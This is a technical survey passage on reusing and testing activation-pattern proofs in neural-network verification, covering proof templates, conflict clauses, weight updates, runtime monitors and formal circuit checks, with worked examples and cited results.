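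So the 5-minute proof, the part meant to be reusable, contributed only to Property 1. In the other two cases, the layer 5 pattern only helped to choose the closed patterns. If those patterns' boxes were mostly flat, like the ones Gopinath and colleagues list, removing them from A would have left almost all of A's volume to be proved directly. Much of the gain may then have come from splitting A into pieces and running the solver on them in parallel.

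The timings can't settle this, because they compare parallel jobs with one direct run. The server had eight cores, and eight jobs of an hour and a half each would use 12 hours of computing, more than the 5 hours Property 3 took directly. The paper doesn't give the number of jobs, and if there were more jobs than cores, even the elapsed time was longer than the longest job. A fairer comparison would divide A into boxes without patterns and run those in parallel too. In their 2025 tool paper, Gopinath and colleagues repeat that a pattern can be reused for other requirements but don't add a new example.

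The same rule can explain individual predictions. Gopinath and colleagues start with all of an input's values fixed, then free them one at a time as long as the remaining ones still imply the pattern σ. In one encounter, the intruder was directly behind the ownship at a distance of 48,608. The distance and the two angles were enough to imply a layer 2 pattern for the clear-of-conflict advisory, so neither aircraft's speed mattered. If a solver has proved that the pattern implies the advisory, those three values guarantee it, and the same proof can support explanations of other encounters.

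### Proof templates

Some verification tasks, such as checking whether changing any combination of a few pixels could change an image's class, involve thousands of similar queries. A verifier can save work by reusing a template, a box of values at a hidden layer with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The verifier has already proved that all values in the box lead to the right class. For a new query, it calculates the range of each neuron at that layer. If all the ranges fit inside the template, it can skip the remaining layers.

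This is the same two-step rule, with a template in place of σ. A layer pattern is a very rough template. It allows an "on" neuron any value above zero, an "off" neuron only zero, and a free neuron any value from zero up. Other templates have tighter limits, which makes them easier to prove but ties them more closely to one image. To build one, the verifier finds the largest ball around the image that it can prove, takes the ranges of neuron values at the chosen layer, and widens them until the rest of the proof would fail.

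Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates stop being worthwhile. Suppose the network has L layers that all take equally long to process, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the queries fit inside it. The speedup is then

> 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where c is the cost of making and checking templates, as a share of the normal running time. For example, take a seven-layer network with a template at layer 3 that fits 60% of the queries. It saves 0.6 × 4/7, or 34%, of the work. If c is 5%, verification runs 1.4 times as fast. If fewer than about 9% of the queries fit, it runs slower than it would without templates. An earlier layer saves more work per match, but fewer queries usually match there.

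Whether queries match depends partly on their activation patterns. If a neuron is unstable (able to be either on or off) in any query that fits inside a template, it is also unstable in the template, because the template's range is at least as wide. When queries have different unstable neurons, a template that fits them all has many unstable neurons, and its bounds are usually too loose for a proof.

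Das and colleagues measured how many neurons are stable across most of an image's queries. They never found a neuron that was always on in one query and always off in another. So the neurons that are stable in every query form an activation pattern that all the queries share, and templates tend to work well when that pattern fixes the states of most neurons in the layer. But on two CIFAR-10 networks, few queries fit the template even though most neurons in the early layers were stable across queries, because the neurons' ranges didn't match.

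Networks trained to be provably robust generally had more matching queries than ordinary networks. The study's main experiments cover 48 combinations of network, query generator and verification method, with 750,000 queries for each network. Always using one template at layers 2 and 3 made verification anywhere from 1.91 times as fast to 14% slower. Das and colleagues built FastCert, which tests templates on 200 queries per image and then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. It averaged 1.13 times the speed of the fixed choice. On one MNIST network, choosing better layers raised the share of matching queries from 0.5% to 89%.

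All these templates are for queries about a single image, and Das and colleagues leave sharing templates between images to future work. A proved layer pattern already applies to every image, which makes it much harder to prove.

### Combinations without a counterexample

A solver that splits on neurons proves many intermediate results. Suppose it is searching a set of inputs A for a violation of B. Each time it rules out a violation under some combination c of on/off neuron states, it has proved that A and c together imply B. This is a proved pattern restricted to A, the same kind of statement that Gopinath and colleagues proved for their closed patterns. Solvers usually discard these results when the query ends.

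Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep excluded combinations of neuron states as conflict clauses. Each clause requires any counterexample to differ from the excluded combination in at least one neuron. In the small network, a search for inputs that get class 2 can exclude {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}. If a later search sets N₁₁ to on, the clause forces N₁₂ to be on, so the verifier doesn't need to split on N₁₂. Marabou passes the clauses to a separate logic solver, which makes these deductions.

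Reuse is valid only if the new query is at least as strict as the old one and concerns the same network. A combination with no counterexample in a ball of radius 0.2 has none in a ball of radius 0.1, but a larger ball might contain one. Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Finding the largest safe ball around an MNIST image.** The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
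- **Checking a controller for spacecraft docking.** The solver halves the input region whenever a query times out. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
- **Finding a small set of pixels that guarantees a traffic sign's class.** The average set shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels. Just 70 of the 1,000 images produced any clauses that the solver could reuse.

The solver uses only a small share of the clauses. In the MNIST task it recorded about 107 clauses per image, which led to about eight deductions or excluded cases. One reason may be that a clause can include splits the proof didn't need. *PICID* (2025) traces which states the proof used and removes the rest. This again coarsens the pattern, since a shorter combination is looser and excludes more cases.

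The condition for reuse also limits how much clauses could help with activation patterns. Strengthening a failed pattern or lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 makes the query stricter, so every clause from the earlier attempt remains valid. But coarsening, which needs hundreds of solver calls, loosens the query after each success, so clauses from earlier calls may no longer hold.

### When the weights change

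*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* warns that fine-tuning a network can invalidate an earlier safety result. If the result was proved for a pattern, the new weights change both the network's output and the set of inputs that produce the pattern, whereas a ball specification still covers the same inputs.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the N₁₂-to-N₂₁ weight in the small network from −0.2 to −0.05. The input (5.6, 4.4) then turns on both N₂₁, with value 0.1, and N₂₂, with value 0.4, and gets class 2, so the pattern {N₂₁ on} no longer guarantees class 1. The pattern {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} still guarantees it, because the changed weight has no effect when N₁₂ is zero.

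Quantization stores weights with less precision to save memory and time. If we round every weight in the original small network to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the weights −0.2 and 0.1 both become zero. {N₂₁ on} still guarantees class 1, but its cone widens from 158° to 180° and now contains (4, 3), which changes from class 2 to class 1. So proving the guarantee again after quantization doesn't show that the pattern still covers the same inputs.

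Pruning removes weights or whole neurons. If it removes a neuron that the pattern fixes, the pattern loses that condition, and the looser pattern needs its own proof. Retraining from scratch can make a pattern meaningless, because neurons have no natural order. Suppose a second training run produced the small network with N₁₁ and N₁₂ swapped, along with their weights. It would compute the same function, but {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} would now guarantee class 2.

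If a proof is split at a hidden layer, half of it can still hold after the network changes. The pattern {N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off} guarantees class 1 because y₁ − y₂ equals 2·N₂₁ whenever N₂₂ is off. This argument uses only the output weights, so it still holds if the hidden layers change. If the output weights change instead, the proof that a box of inputs produces the pattern still holds, because it uses only the hidden layers. In the original network, {N₂₁ on} alone also guarantees class 1, but only because the two neurons are never on together, which a change to the hidden layers could alter. Including the redundant condition that N₂₂ is off can therefore make the pattern easier to reuse.

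*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses a similar shortcut for ranges of neuron values. When only the last layer changes, its method restarts the calculation from the last unchanged layer.

We can also allow for a small change in advance. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) transfers robustness proofs from a pruned network to the original. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, one class's lead over another can differ by at most 2τ. So if the right class always leads by more than 2τ in the pruned network, it also leads in the original.

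That theorem applies to balls. A proof for a pattern would also have to cover inputs that narrowly miss the pattern, because the change could push them into it. The lead can also be arbitrarily small inside a pattern region. For {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}, the lead equals N₁₁, which approaches zero near the tip of the cone, so no positive τ would work for the whole region.

### Reusing the search instead of the proof

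Most work on updated networks uses the old proof as a guide to a new one rather than trying to preserve it. IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), saves the tree of on/off splits from the original network's proof. The activation patterns at the ends of the tree together cover every input, whatever the weights are, because each neuron is always either on or off. IVAN checks each pattern again on the updated network and makes further splits only where a check fails. It also drops splits that helped little the first time.

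In one case, this cut the tree from 345 subproblems to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to under 2. The overall gain depends on how much the network has changed:

| Change to the weights | Speedup on five image classifiers |
|---|---|
| rounding to 16-bit integers | 1.87 to 4.43 times |
| rounding to 8-bit integers | 1.25 to 2.02 times |
| random changes of 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
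| random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

With random changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks. For ACAS Xu, it was 9.5 times as fast as starting from scratch after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding, but in those tests it reused splits of the input ranges rather than neuron states.

Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old tree is sufficient if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. The permitted change is

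> (the smallest proved lead) / (‖C‖ · η),

where C is the list of coefficients that turns the scores into a lead, and η is the largest possible size of the list of values entering the last layer. Both this size and the size of the weight change are the square root of a sum of squares.

In the box used earlier, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0, class 1 leads by at least 0.1. The lead is y₁ − y₂, so C is (1, −1) and its size is √2. N₂₁ is at most 1 and N₂₂ is zero, so η is 1. The four output weights can therefore change by a combined size of up to about 0.07 without affecting the result. If a pattern's region is unbounded, η may be infinite, and the formula then gives a limit of zero.

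*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) similarly adapts templates to quantized and pruned versions of a network, and reports verification up to 4.1 times as fast. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the verifier itself changes the network. It first tries to prove a property on a smaller network with merged neurons. If that fails, it splits some of the merged neurons again and keeps the earlier conclusions that still hold.

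### Proving a range of weights

Another approach is to prove a property for a set of networks at once, then keep the updated network within that set. For example, {N₂₁ on} guarantees class 1 in the small network as long as the weight from N₁₂ to N₂₁ is −0.1 or lower and the other weights stay the same. After proving this once, we could change that weight from −0.2 to −0.15 without a new proof, but not to −0.05.

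*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) looks for the largest connected region of weights in which every network satisfies a given specification. If training would move the weights outside this region, the method projects them back. The guarantee then holds for any training data and any learning algorithm. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the method to networks that choose actions, so that they can learn new tasks without losing behaviour already proved safe. It uses interval bounds, which become looser with each layer, so deeper networks leave less room for updates.

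Such a method could use "σ implies P" as its specification. This would be harder than the usual case because the set of inputs that produce σ also changes with the weights.

### Patterns after retraining

No published study seems to have tested whether proved activation patterns still hold after a network is retrained, pruned or quantized. Gopinath and colleagues list network repair among Prophecy's applications. NNrepair uses mined patterns as a standard of correct behaviour as it searches for weight changes, but this doesn't show how many patterns a solver could still prove on the repaired network.

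IVAN's results offer indirect evidence. The combinations of neuron states that organized the old proof usually remained useful after rounding, but were much less useful after large random changes. However, those combinations came from robustness queries, which only cover inputs close to one image. A pattern that covers a whole class could be more fragile, because a single exception anywhere in its region breaks the guarantee.

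A fairly simple, direct test would be to update the network in several ways and rerun the solver on a set of proved patterns. Researchers would also need to measure coverage again, because the inputs that match a pattern can change even if its guarantee still holds. Checking an old pattern should take much less computation than finding and shrinking a new one.

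## How well do patterns work when they are tested but not proved?

Most applications of activation patterns don't use a solver, often because the network is too large for one. Researchers instead test the patterns on data they didn't use for mining. Such a test can only estimate a pattern's error rate. If 300 held-out inputs match a pattern and all have the property it predicts, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% on similar inputs.

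The estimate doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses, and it is too optimistic if we test many patterns and keep the best. A pattern with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 matching inputs, so out of 1,000 such patterns, about 370 would show no errors.

### Leaving the network early

A pattern in an early layer can save computation. In the small network, an input that produces {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} always gets class 1, so a program could return class 1 without computing the later layers. If it used the unproved pattern {N₁₂ off} instead, it would also return class 1 for (−1, 0), where the full network gives a tie.

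In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and an accuracy of 99.43%. They mined patterns from its first pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons, and measured each pattern's accuracy on 5,000 validation images. Using only patterns that scored above 98%, they cut the running time by 22%, and accuracy fell to 99.03%. Patterns from a later pooling layer saved less time but reduced accuracy less.

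The loss of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy raises the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97, an increase of 70%. The extra errors come only from images that leave early. If all images take about the same time to process, at least 22% of them must have left early, because an early exit can't save more than an image's whole running time. The shortcut therefore adds a net error for between 0.4% and 1.8% of the images that use it, which fits the 98% threshold.

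If the patterns were proved, the shortcut couldn't change any answer. Gopinath and colleagues argue that proving them is often not worth the effort here, since other methods of simplifying networks also lose a little accuracy. Their argument is reasonable for a digit reader whose inputs resemble the test set.

### Warning about unfamiliar inputs

A monitor runs alongside a network and flags predictions that may be unreliable. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early one from on/off states:

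1. Choose a ReLU layer near the output.
2. For each class, store the layer's states for every training image that the network classifies correctly.
3. When a new image arrives, compare its states with those stored for the predicted class. Raise a warning if they differ from every stored record on more than γ neurons.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 coarsens the patterns. The record "off, off, on" becomes three patterns, each with one neuron free. The researchers choose γ using validation data, whereas the methods of Geng and colleagues would use a solver. They store the records in binary decision diagrams, which make lookups fast but become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's score.

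On MNIST, they monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a network with an error rate of 1.19%. The counts in this table are the whole numbers that match their percentages for 10,000 images:

| γ | Warnings | Errors among the warnings | Share of the network's 119 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

Even at γ = 0, a prediction that triggers a warning is nine times as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen prediction. Cheng and colleagues emphasize γ = 2, where the monitor gives no warning for 99.4% of images and nearly a third of the predictions it flags are wrong. But at that setting it misses 100 of the 119 errors.

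They also monitored a traffic sign network, but only for stop signs. At γ = 3, 54.54% of the warnings were for images the network had misclassified. The published percentages fit a set of just 240 images, which would make this 6 of 11 warnings.

The monitor does have one exact guarantee. If it raises a warning, no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced neuron states within the monitor's distance threshold of the input's. This guarantee needs no solver because it concerns only the stored records. A warning shows that the input is unfamiliar, but not that the prediction is wrong, and most of the MNIST warnings were for correct predictions. The prediction can also be wrong when the monitor gives no warning.

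The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) reports that researchers later used on/off records to detect unfamiliar inputs better than other methods of the time could.

### Comparing monitors

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared three tools that predict whether a network's answer is correct:

- **Prophecy** learns a decision tree for each layer from examples the network got right and wrong. The layers vote on a new input, and a tie counts as "uncertain".
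- **SelfChecker** compares the values in each layer with those of the training examples. It raises an alarm if most layers point to a different class from the network's answer.
- **DeepInfer** works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the inputs, then checks how many of them a new input violates.

DeepInfer generally did best, though the researchers had to modify it to accept images. Prophecy was the only tool that handled both images and tables of data without changes. SelfChecker used the most resources. Two of Prophecy's developers co-wrote the study, which makes its result in favor of a rival tool more credible.

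To score the tools, Pinconschi and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

> (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors the tool flags, FN the number of errors it misses, FP the number of correct answers it flags, and TN the number of correct answers it doesn't flag. A perfect tool has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 1, and random guessing scores about 0. The choice of measure matters because networks are usually right. The image network in this test classifies 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a tool that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of the network's 1,955 errors and 239 of its 8,045 correct answers, which gives a coefficient of 0.68.

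The networks limit what the comparison can show. Apart from the CIFAR-10 network, the study used 29 small networks for tabular data. Each of the nine credit-risk networks got 67 of 100 test cases right, which suggests that they give every applicant the same answer. If so, predicting their errors is the same task as classifying the applicants, and a good score wouldn't show that a tool had learned anything about a network's reliability.

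The researchers also had trouble reproducing earlier results. They matched SelfChecker's published figures closely, but DeepInfer's for only two of its four datasets.

A monitor has to check every input, so speed matters too. The current version of Prophecy can run an input through the stored decision tree instead of searching a list of rules. Gopinath and colleagues report that this cut the checking time by about 70% on average.

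### Rules about features people can name

Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues proposed in 2023 using patterns to predict features people can name, which would connect a network's neurons to written requirements. They tried this in two case studies and described the results as initial evidence that the idea is feasible. The replication study *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* then found higher precision on MNIST and a second dataset than earlier work had reported. It also examined how the results depend on the network's architecture, its training and the choice of features.

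High precision doesn't show that a network uses the feature people had in mind. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) labels the feature "Line" as present in every image of a 1, 4 or 7 and absent from all others, without checking whether the image contains a line. Since an MNIST network separates the ten digits, neurons near its output could probably predict almost any group of three digits, even one with no visual feature in common. Comparing these results with rules mined for arbitrary groups of digits would show how much of the precision has to do with lines.

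One of the paper's example rules predicts the digit 1 whenever one neuron's activation is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94. Both conditions are upper limits, so any image that barely activates the two neurons matches, even if it doesn't look like a digit. Testing the rule only on images of digits can't show how it behaves on other images.

### Following a runway's centre line

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to a network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network uses a single camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. They counted an estimate as correct if the distance was within 1 metre of the true value and the angle within 5 degrees.

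The researchers mined 396 patterns for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones from 13,885 simulator images, each with a support of at least 10 images. One pattern, in which five neurons are off, predicts that the distance estimate is correct and has a support of 1,792 images. The pixels that most affected those neurons were in the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, where an expert would look. For a pattern that predicts errors, the most influential pixels in one scene followed a blue line on the ground, which may have caused the error.

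Marabou couldn't handle this network, and a simpler replacement that Kadron and colleagues trained wasn't accurate enough, so they tested the patterns on 2,777 other images. They report very good precision for the correct patterns and more than 70% for the incorrect ones. The images come from continuous runs, so neighbouring frames look much alike. If the test images came from the same runs as the images used to mine the patterns, many would be near copies of them, and precision on a new runway could be lower.

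The case study also includes a safety property that requires the estimated distance to be at most 10 metres, the limit of the runway. The property holds for every image, even one taken from an aircraft that has left the runway, because the network's code caps the estimate at 10 metres.

For proofs, the researchers used TinyNet, a much smaller network for the same job. It takes 128 input values and has three hidden layers with 32 ReLU neurons in all, and its estimates have no cap. The researchers took runs of consecutive images that matched a pattern and drew a box around each run. Marabou then checked whether the estimated distance stays within 10 metres for every input in the box that matches the pattern. It proved this for 33 of the 111 runs with at least five images.

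In some cases the proof worked without the pattern, which had only helped to choose the images. The researchers could prove nothing for random sequences of images, but this may be because those sequences vary more, which would make the boxes larger. In a separate set of 58 runs, Marabou found counterexamples for 19. Engineers can study these as possible failures, since each one lies within the range of a real sequence.

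### Repair, poisoned inputs and testing

Gopinath and colleagues summarize three other uses in their 2025 tool paper. The first is network repair, with the NNrepair tool described earlier. The second is defending against hidden triggers that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. A tool called AntidoteRT compares patterns from clean images with patterns from images containing the trigger, then flags new images that probably contain it and predicts their correct class. The third is software testing, where patterns can label unlabelled inputs and measure how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests exercises.

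### VGG-19 and adversarial images

The largest network Geng and colleagues studied is VGG-19, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They mined patterns for five of these classes, including box turtles and stone walls, from the 8,192 neurons in the network's fully connected layers. The patterns fix between 691 and 1,978 neurons and cover, on average, about 40% of each class's training images. They cover 29% to 40% of test images.

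They then took correctly classified images that matched their class's pattern. For each image, they used two standard attacks to generate 100 altered images that the network misclassified. The patterns rejected all of the altered images. The researchers see this as evidence that a pattern can serve as a practical certificate for a prediction, even without a proof.

The patterns also reject about 60% of unaltered training images of the right class, so they may reject many harmless alterations too. A comparison group, made by adding the same amount of random noise to each image without changing the predicted class, would show how much of the rejection is specific to attacks.

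The attacks were also designed only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew the pattern could search for images that change the answer and still match the pattern. Marabou found such an image for the digit 9 on MNIST, and nobody can yet run the same search exhaustively on VGG-19.

Geng and colleagues also tested the shorter patterns from OptAdvPrune, and these rejected every altered image too. This test partly overlaps with how the patterns were made, because OptAdvPrune chooses neurons to reject its own adversarial examples, and new examples from the same attacks will often change some of the same neurons.

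### Chance patterns in CLIP

The CLIP rules described earlier had no exceptions on the training pictures but did no better than chance on test pictures. The published figures imply that the training set had only 300 correctly classified pictures and 48 errors.

The search can find patterns even in noise. If a recorded value were random, the six pictures with the lowest readings would all be errors with a probability of about 1 in 190,000. But the search covers 263,168 values per picture and can use the low or high end of each, so we should expect nearly three such groups by chance. Each would give a one-condition rule with perfect training precision and a support of six. A decision tree repeats the search at every split, so it can soon find much larger groups.

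On the test set, the rule for errors matched 4 of 49 errors (8%) and 7 of 100 correct predictions (7%). Errors also made up a far larger share of the test set than of the full collection of 5,173 pictures, where CLIP was right 98.12% of the time and made about 97 errors. At the same match rates, the rule would flag about 8 of those errors and 355 correct predictions. CLIP would be wrong on only about 2% of the flagged pictures, about the same as for pictures picked at random.

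Gopinath and colleagues tried to improve the rules by mining separate ones for cars and trucks. Their rule for correctly classified cars had a test precision of 59%, compared with the 34% of test pictures that were correctly classified cars. A rule that selected every car would have had a higher precision, 70%, because CLIP classified 50 of the 71 cars correctly. The rule for correctly classified trucks also had a precision of 59%, while selecting every truck would have given 64%.

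More examples of errors would help, but the experiment already used about as many as the collection contains. A simple safeguard would be to shuffle the labels "correct" and "error" among the training pictures and mine the rules again. If the shuffled labels give equally good training results, the original training results are no evidence that the original rules are real.

### Networks without an off state

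Solvers can delete a neuron that is off because its ReLU outputs exactly zero. This isn't true of the smooth activation functions that many newer networks use.

The runway network uses ELU, which keeps a positive sum s and replaces any other sum with eˢ − 1, a value between −1 and 0. Kadron and colleagues count an ELU neuron as off if its value is zero or less, but such a neuron still affects the next layer. In the small network with ReLU, every input that switches both first-layer neurons off gives a tie. If we replace ReLU with ELU, the inputs (−1, 0) and (−5, −5) still switch both neurons off, but (−1, 0) gets class 2 and (−5, −5) gets class 1.

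GELU, a common choice in Transformers, multiplies the sum s by the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. Its output is negative for negative sums, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 near s = −0.75 and approaching zero as s becomes more negative. With either function, fixing the sign of every neuron doesn't make the network linear, so a complete signature no longer gives a linear program, and its region may not be convex.

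Researchers can replace on and off with a threshold learned from data, as Prophecy did for CLIP and NEUROLOGIC did for the language model DistilBERT. The threshold's meaning depends on whether it applies to a neuron's output or to the sum that goes into the activation function. A GELU output is below −0.05 only when the sum is between about −1.95 and −0.11, so a single threshold on the output can set both a lower and an upper bound on the sum. Applying the threshold to the sum avoids this.

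A monitor can also divide each neuron's values into several intervals. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes one that uses two bits per neuron, enough for four intervals. It can also store every combination of intervals that could result from changing a training input's values in an earlier layer by up to a small limit. An input whose values in that layer stay within this limit of a training input's values then can't cause a warning. The simpler monitors lack this guarantee.

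Finer intervals make it harder to measure how unfamiliar an input is. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out that the number of differing bits loses its physical meaning when a neuron has more than one bit. If the four intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, while jumping from the first to the third changes only one.

### Testing and proving the same claim

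In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how often a claim about a network's inner workings passes a test but fails a stricter check with a solver. They studied circuits rather than activation patterns. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that gives nearly the same scores as the whole network when the other components are fixed at values such as zero.

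To find a circuit, the researchers remove components one at a time and keep each removal if the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. They ran this search in two ways. One version checks agreement on sampled inputs. The other uses the α,β-CROWN solver to check it for every input in a ball around each sample, by placing the network and the circuit side by side with shared inputs and bounding the difference between their scores. The solver then checked whether the circuits from the first version also agreed throughout the balls:

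| Task | Tested circuits that passed | Average size, tested and proved | Average time, tested and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the second version pass by construction, and they are only slightly larger. So a few extra components were enough to make the claim hold throughout the balls, but testing on sampled inputs didn't identify them. A circuit that fails the check may still be right on most inputs, since the solver looks for the worst input in each ball and ordinary images may never come close to it. The search also makes failures more likely, because it removes components until the circuit only just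 passes the test.

A single pass is enough to make a proved pattern minimal, but it isn't always enough for a circuit. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass is enough under stricter conditions, which include checking the circuit against a range of values for the removed components instead of one fixed value.

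Their experiments cover only small vision networks, and they acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.
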